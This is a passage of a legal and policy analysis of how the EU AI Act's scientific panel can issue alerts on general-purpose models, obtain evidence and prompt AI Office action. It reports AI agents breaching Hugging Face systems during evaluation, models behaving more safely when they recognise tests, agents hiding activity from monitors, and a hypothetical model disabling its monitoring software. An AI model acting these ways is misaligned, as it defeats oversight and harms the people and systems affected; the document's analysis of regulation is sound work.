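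A panel opinion is more flexible than an alert because it can cover a whole industry, a testing method or a particular safety framework. But unlike an alert, an opinion does not start a procedure in which the AI Office must decide whether to act. The panel can also help with enforcement without issuing an alert. In autumn 2026, for example, it contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

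Members sit on the panel in a personal capacity, so they can also speak for themselves. If Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and panel member, called a model dangerous in an interview, newspapers would probably report it more widely than an opinion on evaluation methods. But the interview would have no legal effect, and Bengio could not use confidential information from the panel's work.

Article 89 gives "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model, the right to complain that the model's provider has infringed the Act. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, they must name the provisions concerned and explain why they think the provider has infringed them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties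 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A downstream provider can therefore formally accuse a model's provider of inadequate risk mitigation, whereas the panel can include such an accusation in an alert only as part of its reasons for suspecting a risk.

The firm may be reluctant to use this right because it has to identify itself and may depend on the provider for the model at the centre of its product. It is also unlikely to know much about the provider's internal safety work. Employees know more, and the AI Act Whistleblower Tool lets people with a professional link to a provider report possible violations anonymously. A whistleblower is probably best placed to reveal that a company has an impressive framework but ignores it in practice.

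A provider files a serious-incident report after serious harm has occurred. The panel can issue an alert without waiting for the harm or the report. If it learned of such an incident, it could cite the facts in an alert, since a past incident is good evidence of a concrete risk.

### A danger seen only in a laboratory

Suppose researchers find that a model on sale in the EU can help design a dangerous virus when its safeguards are switched off. Even if nobody has used it for this purpose, the panel could issue an alert on the risk ground, because the Act's definition of risk does not require actual harm. The late discovery would not prevent an alert either, since, according to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market.

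It is difficult to judge whether someone outside the laboratory could do the same. If anyone can download the model, users can remove the safeguards themselves, so the laboratory result applies almost directly. If the model is available only through a paid service, the panel would have to explain how an attacker might get past the safeguards, for example with prompts that have worked on similar models.

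The laboratory result might also support an alert on the classification ground, where the model's capabilities matter even if nobody can yet misuse them. But if the model already counts as having systemic risk, such an alert would add nothing.

### A risk shared by many models

Suppose ten leading models can all write convincing fraudulent emails in every European language. Article 90 refers to "a general-purpose AI model" and requires an alert to include the contact details of its provider, so an alert about the whole industry would not meet its terms. The panel could instead issue ten alerts, each with evidence about one model and a separate vote.

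Article 90 does not require a risk to be unique to one model, and the Act contains no exception for a provider who argues that criminals would simply use one of the other nine. If that argument worked for one provider, it would work for all ten. The availability of alternatives could still affect how much a measure against one company would achieve, but that is a matter for the AI Office.

Some shared risks arise from the combined effects of several models. If thousands of trading agents built on different models sold the same shares at once, they could cause a crash that none of the models would have caused alone. The panel would struggle to show that any particular model poses the risk, so an opinion would suit the problem better than an alert.

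### A model that is not yet on sale in the EU

Whether the panel can issue an alert about a model that isn't on sale depends on why it isn't on sale. If the provider is still developing it, the Act's exclusion for research, development and prototyping seems to apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that such models fall outside the Act until they reach the EU market. On that view, the panel cannot issue an alert about them.

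But Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after "it becomes known" that a model will meet the condition for systemic risk. A company that plans a training run of more than 10^25 operations knows this before the run is finished, so the Act appears to treat some unreleased models as general-purpose models already. The dispute now involves actual incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026), and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

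A company might also use a finished model only inside its own business. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A provider that ran its most capable model for its own staff in Europe could come under the rules without selling it to anyone.

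If the provider sells the model only in the United States, Article 90, read literally, may still allow an alert, because it requires a risk at Union level but does not explicitly require a sale in the EU. For instance, criminals abroad could use the model to attack European hospitals. But the Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market, so the AI Office might have no obligations to enforce against this one. The panel would probably do better to advise the Office informally and prepare an alert in case the provider launches the model in Europe.

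## What evidence the panel can obtain

The provider holds most of the best evidence about a model, including the full test results, the records of what went wrong during development and the versions of the model without safeguards. The scientific panel cannot demand any of this itself, but it can collect public information and ask the Commission to request documents from the provider.

### Evidence that needs no special power

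An alert may include information that panel members gathered themselves, so they can start gathering evidence without anyone's permission. Many developers publish a version of their safety framework, and they often release a "system card" with a new model that describes the model's test results, known weaknesses and safeguards. These documents sometimes contain frank admissions, but the company writes them and decides what to leave out.

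Members can also test models themselves. A university laboratory can examine the internal workings of a downloadable model, but members can only test a paid service as any customer would, without access to those workings.

Incident investigations show what models have done outside a planned test. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, assessed how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its announcement of the assessment, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel, so at least one member of the EU panel knows this evidence well.

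An alert could cite such an assessment, but panel members would have to identify the model behind the agents, since an agent is a model combined with tools and instructions. The UN experts separated their findings on the incident from their discussion of possible developments in more capable agents, and the findings would be much more useful in an alert.

The panel can also hold thematic hearings with stakeholders. Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation, three members can request a hearing, and the chair may then ask the secretariat to organise it. The word "may" suggests that the chair can refuse. For an alert about cyberattacks on hospitals, the panel could invite hospital security staff, the researchers who tested the model and the provider. Nobody has to attend, however, and the Implementing Regulation sets no penalty for a misleading answer.

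The Commission must publish a hearing's participants and conclusions, so the provider would learn that the panel was interested in its model. A hearing could also draw attention to an unfixed flaw. Hearings are therefore better suited to background questions, such as how quickly a hospital would notice an attack, than to questions about a secret weakness in one model.

### What only the provider and the AI Office can see

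The AI Office receives much more information than the public does, at least from companies that have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a signatory to give the Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework has to define levels of risk, describe the safeguards each level would require and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest level its models have reached so far. A panel member who suspected that a new model had crossed one of these levels would want to read the framework's definitions first.

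Signatories have to publish only high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this is needed to reduce risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They can be exempt if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than others. Model reports describe how a company has assessed and limited the risks of one model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls them "basically system cards" that companies have to provide to the AI Office. The public system card may be shorter than the model report, and outsiders cannot compare the two.

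The Code also requires signatories to assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works. The assessment covers whether the framework suits the risks and whether the company has followed it, including every departure and the reasons for it. This may be the company's most useful document for judging whether its framework is adequate. But the Code's clause on notifying the AI Office covers only the framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for the assessment.

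The Implementing Regulation doesn't give panel members automatic access to the AI Office's files. The Office could choose to show them documents when it asks for advice, but they cannot require it to. On a literal reading, the panel might have to ask the Commission to request a framework from a provider even if the Office already has it.

Even an unredacted document is the company's own account of its work. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, three civil society organisations pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about things such as computing power and evaluation results.

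### How the panel asks for a provider's documents

Article 91(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission request information from a provider because the panel has asked for it. The Implementing Regulation sets out the procedure:

1. The secretariat appoints a panel member as rapporteur for a task.
2. At least a third of the members, or 20 out of 60, authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
3. The rapporteur sends the AI Office a request that names the members involved, states its purpose and shows that it is necessary and proportionate.
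4. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, and it must give reasons if it refuses.
5. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission may send the provider a formal request for information.
6. The provider answers the Commission, and the AI Office opens the documents to the rapporteur and contributors through a secure system.

To show necessity, the rapporteur must substantiate that a refusal "will prevent" them from carrying out the task, not just that the documents would help. This is hard to show when the task is to prepare an alert, because an alert requires only a reason to suspect a risk. The AI Office could reply that members with good public evidence can issue the alert without the documents, while members with very little evidence will struggle to explain why they need them. A request is most likely to succeed between these extremes, for instance when two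 published tests contradict each other and the provider's own results would show which is right.

To show proportionality, the rapporteur must limit the amount, scope, detail and type of documents requested to what the task needs. A request for everything a company has written about safety would fail, but a request for the results of its hacking tests on a single model, with the instructions the testers used, would have a much better chance. Members have to describe these documents without having seen them, so those who have worked on similar tests and know what records a company usually keeps have an advantage.

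The whole process could easily take months. The two-week period starts only when the panel's request is complete. The AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the request then counts as incomplete until the rapporteur has supplied it. The Implementing Regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to write to the provider after that decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, and the Commission then sets the deadline for a reply in its request to the provider.

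The Commission can also decline a request that meets every condition, because Article 91(3) says only that it "may" act. The Implementing Regulation provides no appeal. However, the AI Office must regularly report to the Board on the requests and its decisions on them, so member states would notice if it repeatedly refused the panel.

Unlike an email to the company, a formal request obliges the provider to supply the information, and the Commission can fine the provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. This makes the reply more trustworthy than a system card. But the request must state its purpose, so the provider will learn roughly what the panel is looking into.

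The procedure covers only documents and information. It doesn't let panel members test an unreleased model or inspect its inner workings, though the Commission can demand that kind of access for its own evaluations.

The AI Office can still refuse access after the documents have arrived if it foresees a reasonable risk to security or confidentiality. Before getting access, the rapporteur must declare that they will use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. Access is temporary, although the Office can extend it for good reason.

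Suppose a rapporteur obtains test results to help design a benchmark and finds signs that the model can disable the software that monitors it. The declaration's limit on purpose would seem to bar the rapporteur from using those results in an alert. The rapporteur could make a new request that gives the alert as its purpose, or point out the results to the AI Office, which has the same documents.

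### Three readers and 31 votes

The Implementing Regulation allows only the rapporteur and contributors, normally three people, to see confidential evidence, but an alert needs 31 votes. At least 28 of the members who vote for an alert would therefore not have read the confidential evidence behind it. This is an inference from the wording of the rules. The Commission has not publicly explained how the panel should handle the problem.

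The rapporteur can't simply circulate the documents, and a detailed summary could give away the same secrets. A short statement would be safer, for example that the provider's own tests do not contradict the published ones. Even this reveals something about confidential results, so the rapporteur would be wise to agree the wording with the AI Office first. The other members would then have to decide how far to trust three colleagues.

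The AI Office could check the evidence behind an alert even if most of the people who voted for it had never seen that evidence, because the documents reached the panel through the Office. The alert could therefore cite a page number and leave out the details.

The panel would usually do better to base an alert on public evidence that all 60 members can read, and to use confidential documents only to check for mistakes. Once the Commission has the alert, it can demand the remaining evidence from the provider.

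### Alerts that members start themselves

Members may also have difficulty obtaining documents for alerts they start on their own initiative. Only a rapporteur whom the secretariat has appointed for a task can request documents, and these alerts begin without one. The Implementing Regulation provides for a rapporteur once the AI Office has decided to act on an alert, but by then the panel has already voted. It is unclear whether members can use the document-request procedure while they are still drafting an alert, and what follows is again an inference from the text.

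The argument that document requests can't be used for alerts starts from the rule that a rapporteur may request documents "only" for tasks under Article 68(3) of the Act. The rule on hearings mentions both Article 68(3) and Article 90, which covers alerts. If the Commission had wanted document requests to cover alerts, it could have used the same words.

The stronger case is that the panel can request information for an alert. Such a request meets the condition because alerts are among the panel's tasks in Article 68(3), and the Act does not exclude alerts when it allows the panel to seek information. Article 91(3) mistakenly refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", a paragraph about how the Commission selects members. The Implementing Regulation refers to Article 68(3) instead, which must be what the legislators meant.

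On this reading, members who are drafting an alert could ask for one of them to become rapporteur. But under the Implementing Regulation the Commission "may" appoint rapporteurs, so it could decline. Members would also have to reveal that they were working on an alert, which hardly matters if the AI Office shares their concern but is a serious drawback if they suspect that the Commission would rather leave the provider alone.

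The panel's rules of procedure could settle the question, for example by requiring the secretariat to appoint a rapporteur whenever five members ask for one to prepare an alert. The rules were still not on the European Commission's website in early November 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel has addressed this. Uuk reported that the Advisory Forum adopted its own rules on 16 November.

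The Implementing Regulation limits how many people may read a provider's documents, and the panel cannot raise that limit through its rules of procedure. The rules could at least set out what a rapporteur may tell the other members before a vote.

### Why the rules keep access so narrow

The recitals of the Implementing Regulation justify these limits by citing trade secrets, confidential business information and data security. A provider's documents may describe training methods that competitors would pay a lot to learn. They may also contain dangerous details, such as the exact prompts that made a model explain how to grow a virus. The panel's 60 members work at many institutions, and each additional copy of a file increases the risk of theft.

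The law binds all panel members to secrecy. The European Commission's *Recital 151* calls on them to keep the information they obtain in their work confidential, and each has signed a declaration to that effect. They are also subject to Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which imposes professional secrecy on EU officials and committee members even after they leave.

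Given these duties, three readers seem too few for a decision that needs 31 votes. In the days before a vote, the Commission could have let any member read the documents on a secure computer in Brussels, without copying them. That would have added some risk of a leak, but far less than sending the files to 60 universities and institutes.

### Who counts as an independent evaluator

Since provider documents are hard to get, the panel will probably rely heavily on tests by outside researchers. Signatories of the Code must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is similar in safety to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need relevant academic or professional technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols, according to the Future of Life Institute's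 *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

The AI Office's planned scoring system for evaluators will add detail to these criteria, but it will not restrict whose evidence the panel may use. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that the workshop discussion on the system did not cover requirements for panel members or for experts who evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. Article 90 does not list acceptable evidence either. A student's blog post could support an alert if 31 members found it convincing, though the provider would quickly point out any low score or lack of experience.

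The panel could ask some of the same questions about outside testers that the Commission asks about its own evaluators. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months. It also considers contracts with the provider's competitors. Checking for these makes sense for outside tests too, because an evaluator who works for a rival may be tempted to exaggerate a danger.

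### What evaluators can see and publish

A test is more reliable when the tester has more access to the model. Someone who can use only the public version may see it refuse dangerous requests but not learn what it could do if a criminal got around the refusals. For tests under the Code, the Future of Life Institute lists access to the version with the fewest safety measures, the model's written reasoning and some of its internal calculations.

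After a model's release, signatories must still give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the least restricted version, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The Code doesn't say how many evaluators are adequate. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish the criteria they use to assess applications.

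The Code also protects evaluators who publish unfavourable findings. A signatory may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data and not using their findings to make threats. The signatory also cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The Code's example is a finding whose disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. The most alarming results are therefore the most likely to stay unpublished, and the panel may never hear of them unless the evaluator or the AI Office passes them on.

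Companies that have not signed the safety chapter have made none of these commitments. This matters less for Alibaba and DeepSeek, because anyone can download many of their models and test them without the companies' help.

### How far the panel can trust a test result

A published evaluation may still be too vague to support an alert. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that evaluators describe each test separately, explain how they tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and include estimates of uncertainty. These details can change what a result means. If a model breaks into a test system in 6 out of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 80%. With 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to within a few percentage points of 60%.

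More attempts do not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Models increasingly recognised tests in 2026, and they may then act more safely than in ordinary use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found a related problem with agents, which are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity. It left open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

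The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model suspects a test and still breaks into a hospital's network, it has at least shown that it can. The provider might argue that the model thought the hospital was a mock-up and would have left a real one alone, but that concerns the model's intentions, not its abilities. If the model does nothing wrong, the panel can't tell whether it is safe or merely recognised the test.

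A clean test result is not evidence of danger either, so the panel could not issue an alert just because a model seemed to detect that it was being tested. It would need some evidence of risk, such as a difference between the model's behaviour in tests and with real customers. The provider holds most of the records that would show such a difference.

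## What the AI Office must do with an alert

Once the panel has sent an alert, the AI Office controls what happens next. Article 19 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation gives the Office four duties:

- evaluate the alert;
- decide, within two weeks of receiving a complete alert, whether to launch any of the measures in Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act;
- inform the Board before launching a measure;
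- close the alert if it decides not to launch one.

The AI Office decides whether to act on an alert and which measure to use. Under the European Commission's text of Article 90(2), the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering follow-ups, which could suggest that follow-up is automatic, but a recital cannot make the use of those powers mandatory.

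### The two-week deadline

In those two weeks, the Office only has to choose a first step, such as asking the provider for its test results. It does not have to find out by then whether the panel is right.

The Office can also extend the deadline by asking for more information, because the alert then counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. If an alert came in on 1 March, the Office asked for details on 12 March and the panel replied on 10 April, the Office would have until 24 April. The Implementing Regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can do this. It also sets no consequence for missing the deadline, so an alert is neither closed nor upheld if the Office responds late.

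The rule on extra information refers to "the requesting member" and "the request", although an alert comes from the whole panel and is not a request. The drafters seem to have copied the wording from the rules on document requests. The Office will presumably send its questions to whoever led the work on the alert.

### Closing an alert without giving reasons

The Office must state its reasons if it refuses a panel request for a provider's documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help. Article 19 does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

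The AI Office must explain a refusal to request documents for the panel, but the wording of the Implementing Regulation lets it drop an alert without explanation. This is strange because 20 members can authorise a document request, while an alert normally needs 31 votes, a majority of the panel. General EU law may still require an explanation.

The Board may not hear about a closed alert either, because the Office has to report only the measures it takes on alerts. For document requests, it must regularly tell the Board about both the requests and its decisions on them. The panel should at least learn that the alert is closed, because the secure interface for alerts must include a function for closing them.

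Closing an alert does not necessarily mean that the AI Office has rejected it. Designating a model as having systemic risk falls under Article 52, which is not on Article 19's list of measures. If the Office agreed with an alert on the classification ground and wanted only to designate the model, a literal reading would require it to close the alert.

Nothing prevents the panel from sending a new alert with better evidence. The Commission can also return to the matter on its own initiative.

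### The powers an alert can set in motion

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the Commission's powers as a sequence of requests for information, then evaluations, then measures. The Commission is likely to follow that order in practice, but the Act sets separate conditions for each power and does not always require the order.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | The Board's role after an alert |
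|---|---|---|
| Request for information, Article 91(1) | It wants the documents drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or needs other information to assess compliance | The Office informs it |
| Evaluation to check compliance, Article 92(1)(a) | The information it has gathered is insufficient | The Office consults it |
| Evaluation to investigate a risk, Article 92(1)(b) | The model has systemic risk | The Office consults it |
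| Compliance measures, Article 93(1)(a) | They are "necessary and appropriate" for compliance with Articles 53 and 54 | The Office informs it |
| Mitigation measures, Article 93(1)(b) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level | The Office informs it |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93(1)(c) | It is "necessary and appropriate" | The Office informs it |

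### Requests for information

Asking for documents is the easiest step. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission needs no grounds for suspicion to demand the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. For a company that follows the Code of Practice, this presumably includes its safety framework and model reports.

The Office can request other information only if it is necessary for assessing whether the provider complies with the Act. Since an alert need not allege a breach, the Office has to connect its questions to a legal duty. This is simple for a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate such risks. If the panel warned that the model could disable hospital networks, the Office could ask how the provider tested for this and what it did about the results.

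The Office has less to ask about a weaker model. It could check the documentation that Article 53 requires, or whether the provider should have notified the Commission that the model has high-impact capabilities.

ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviews, so it's unclear whether the Commission could compel an employee to be interviewed in a case about a model.

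### Evaluations of the model

Articles 91 to 93 mention alerts only in connection with evaluations. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to investigate a model's systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert" issued on the ground of risk. The Office can then test the model without first asking for documents and finding them insufficient.

The AI Office can investigate a risk directly only if the model is classified as having systemic risk. If the panel sends an alert about an unclassified model, the Office can evaluate the model only to check compliance, and only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. This gives the panel another reason to cite the classification ground as well when it can, because the Office can investigate the risk directly once the Commission designates the model.

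The Office must consult the Board, not just inform it, before starting an evaluation. Uuk reported that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expected to meet again in early March. To start an evaluation between meetings, the Office would have to consult the members in writing or call an extra meeting. It could also meet the two-week deadline by requesting information and consult the Board afterwards.

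An evaluation gives the European Commission much of the access that the panel lacks. Under its procedural rules of July 2026, the Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. They can be given "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", so if a company's own safety team tests a version without safeguards, the Commission could ask for that version too.

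The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. Otherwise the provider might see which prompts the evaluators tried and fix only the weaknesses those prompts exposed.

Before demanding access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The Office may learn what to examine, and the provider may persuade it that a full evaluation is unnecessary.

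The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators directly, whereas most other experts must first answer a public call. The provider may object to an evaluator's expertise or independence. To give the Commission grounds to end the appointment, the objection must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

### Mitigation, restriction and withdrawal

*Article 93* lets the European Commission "request" measures from providers, but these requests are effectively binding because the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

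Even a persuasive alert cannot justify mitigation measures on its own. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk to issue an alert, but the Commission can request measures only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. If the evaluation shows that the model can break into hospital networks, for example, the Commission could ask the provider to block certain uses or strengthen the model's refusals.

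Article 93 does not explicitly require an evaluation before the Commission asks a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even though these are the harshest measures in the article. The measure only has to be necessary and appropriate. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that a withdrawal was necessary without strong evidence, and a court would want to know why a milder measure wasn't enough.

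The procedural rules allow the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find a prima facie infringement, meaning that the provider appears to have broken the Act. An alert may provide good evidence of urgency, but it need not identify an infringement, so the Office would have to find one itself.

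A provider might challenge interim measures in court by arguing that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators never granted. The Commission adopted the rules that allow these measures under provisions of the Act about evaluations and fines, but those provisions do not mention interim measures. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

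### The missing reference to Article 55

Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to make a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign companies. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the four safety duties for models with systemic risk, and the official text of July 2026 still has this omission. Read literally, Article 93(1)(a) does not let the Commission tell a company to improve its risk assessment or rewrite its safety framework.

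At least part of this omission looks like an oversight. A provider that fails to report a serious incident breaks Article 55, and nobody needs to test a model before telling the company to file a report. The legislators may have intended the rest. Telling a company how to make its model safer interferes much more with its business than asking for a missing document, so it would make sense to require an evaluation first.

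The Commission has other ways to enforce Article 55. It can demand information under Article 91 about an unreported incident, request mitigation measures after an evaluation, or fine the provider for the breach. As Mishcon's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out, the Commission also has exclusive powers to "supervise and enforce" the whole chapter on general-purpose models, which includes Article 55.

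This general power probably does not fill the gap in Article 93. If the Commission used point (a) to order a company to comply with Article 55 and then fined it for ignoring the order, the company could plausibly argue that the order had no legal basis. Fining the company for breaking Article 55 would be safer.

### Binding commitments

The AI Office may also start a structured dialogue before it requests measures. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers to implement mitigation measures, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

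Both sides have reasons to prefer such a deal. The provider helps to design the measures and avoids an embarrassing decision, while the Commission gets a safer model without years of litigation. The drawback is that nobody has to decide whether the provider complied with the Act, so an alert could lead to changes in a model without any ruling on the company's safety framework.

The Commission can reopen proceedings it closed after such a deal if the provider breaks its commitments, if the provider gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

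It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a company just for breaking a binding commitment. The Act allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", and a company that volunteers a measure has not, strictly speaking, received a request. The Commission could avoid the problem by formally requesting the same measure, if the conditions for a request are met.

### Fines

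The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower cap of 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same cap for every offence.

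The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, which include Article 55;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93.

A company could therefore be fined after an alert, for instance for misleading the Office about its tests, even if the panel was wrong about the risk.

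The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can see the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed, but it has no general right to the panel's correspondence or internal papers. It would probably not see the alert unless the Commission relied on it. The Commission therefore has good reason to base its case on its own evaluation, which would also keep arguments about the panel's impartiality out of court.

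When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made, including under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Providers can also challenge other decisions, since Mishcon's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court can review all Commission decisions under the Act.

The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. The period restarts whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, such as requesting information or inviting the provider to a structured dialogue. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. The first fines could take a while. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online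 services, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### What the Commission can do without an alert

The Commission can take all of these steps without an alert from the panel. The rule on evaluations allows them "in particular" after an alert, so an alert is only one example of when they can happen. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. There is no public sign that an alert prompted them.

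An alert gives the Commission no new powers. Its main legal effect is to make the AI Office decide on a concern that it could otherwise leave unexamined for months. It may also make an evaluation easier to defend, because a provider that called the evaluation arbitrary would have to explain why the Office should have ignored a reasoned warning from most of the panel.

### The panel's role after an alert

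If the Office decides to launch a measure, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors, in consultation with the panel's chair, to advise the Commission on adopting it. The Commission therefore cannot exclude the panel after receiving the alert, but Article 19 does not require it to follow the advice.

The three advisers have no formal say in whether the Office acts, because they are appointed after that decision, but they can influence what it does. If the Office plans to request information, they could suggest which test results to ask for. If it later wants mitigation measures, they could warn that a proposed filter would be easy to get around.

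The secretariat can choose members who neither wrote the alert nor voted for it. Those who wrote it know the evidence best, but a member who opposed it might be better at spotting weak points that the provider's lawyers would attack. Choosing some of each would probably serve the Commission well.

Article 19 also doesn't specify which of the provider's documents the advisers may see. The Implementing Regulation grants access to documents that the Commission obtained at the panel's request, but after an alert the Commission will often request information on its own behalf. The Office would have to share at least some of the provider's answers for the advisers to assess the case.

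The impartiality check for panel members whom the Commission appoints as evaluators would also apply to the three advisers, because their work is an assigned task.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The 36 people Stan counted in the evaluation unit in late July 2026 are only part of the AI Office. Earlier in the year, the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reported these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. The latest public figure for the safety unit is about 40, from a New York Times report of 27 September cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

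These numbers probably refer to the same unit, counted at different times or in different ways. The unit for regulation and compliance would also work on many cases. Together the two units had 71 people around the start of August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, for a total of roughly 110. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

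Filling the posts may be difficult. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had recruited some excellent researchers but still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Alessandro Abate, a professor at the University of Oxford, has since become the lead scientific adviser.

Forty people can read an alert and choose a first step within two weeks. Finding time to evaluate a leading model thoroughly is much harder, especially if several companies need attention at once. An overstretched Office might therefore prefer to ask the panel for more details, send the provider a list of questions or close the alert. The Commission can bring in panel members and other outside experts to help with testing, but its own staff would still have to negotiate access, check the results and defend them against the provider's lawyers.

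## From a suspected risk to a finding that a safety framework is inadequate

Even if the panel is right about the risk from a model, the AI Office has to work out whether the provider's safety framework was to blame. The Act has no separate procedure for declaring a framework inadequate, so such a finding would have to be part of another decision, most likely one that fines the provider for breaking Article 55.

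### What the Code requires of a framework

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps the systemic risks from their models "acceptable". The table lists the main requirements, with invented examples of companies that fall short.

| Subject | What the company must do | Example of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Cover four named risks and search for others in a structured way | It looks only at the four named risks |
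| Deciding what is acceptable | Set measurable risk tiers, explain why they keep risk acceptable and leave a safety margin | Its top tier is "severe hacking ability", with no test for it |
| Limiting risks | Describe the safeguards for each tier and make them robust against deliberate attacks | Users get past a filter by rephrasing their request |
| Allocating responsibility | Decide who oversees, manages, monitors and checks systemic risk | Nobody checks the product team's risk assessments |
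| Updating | Reassess the framework at least once a year and keep a log of changes | Its tests no longer suit the way it trains models |
| Reporting | Send the AI Office the framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents | Its model report leaves out a failed test |

The four named risks are loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the company must define tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may use other criteria for other risks if tiers do not suit them.

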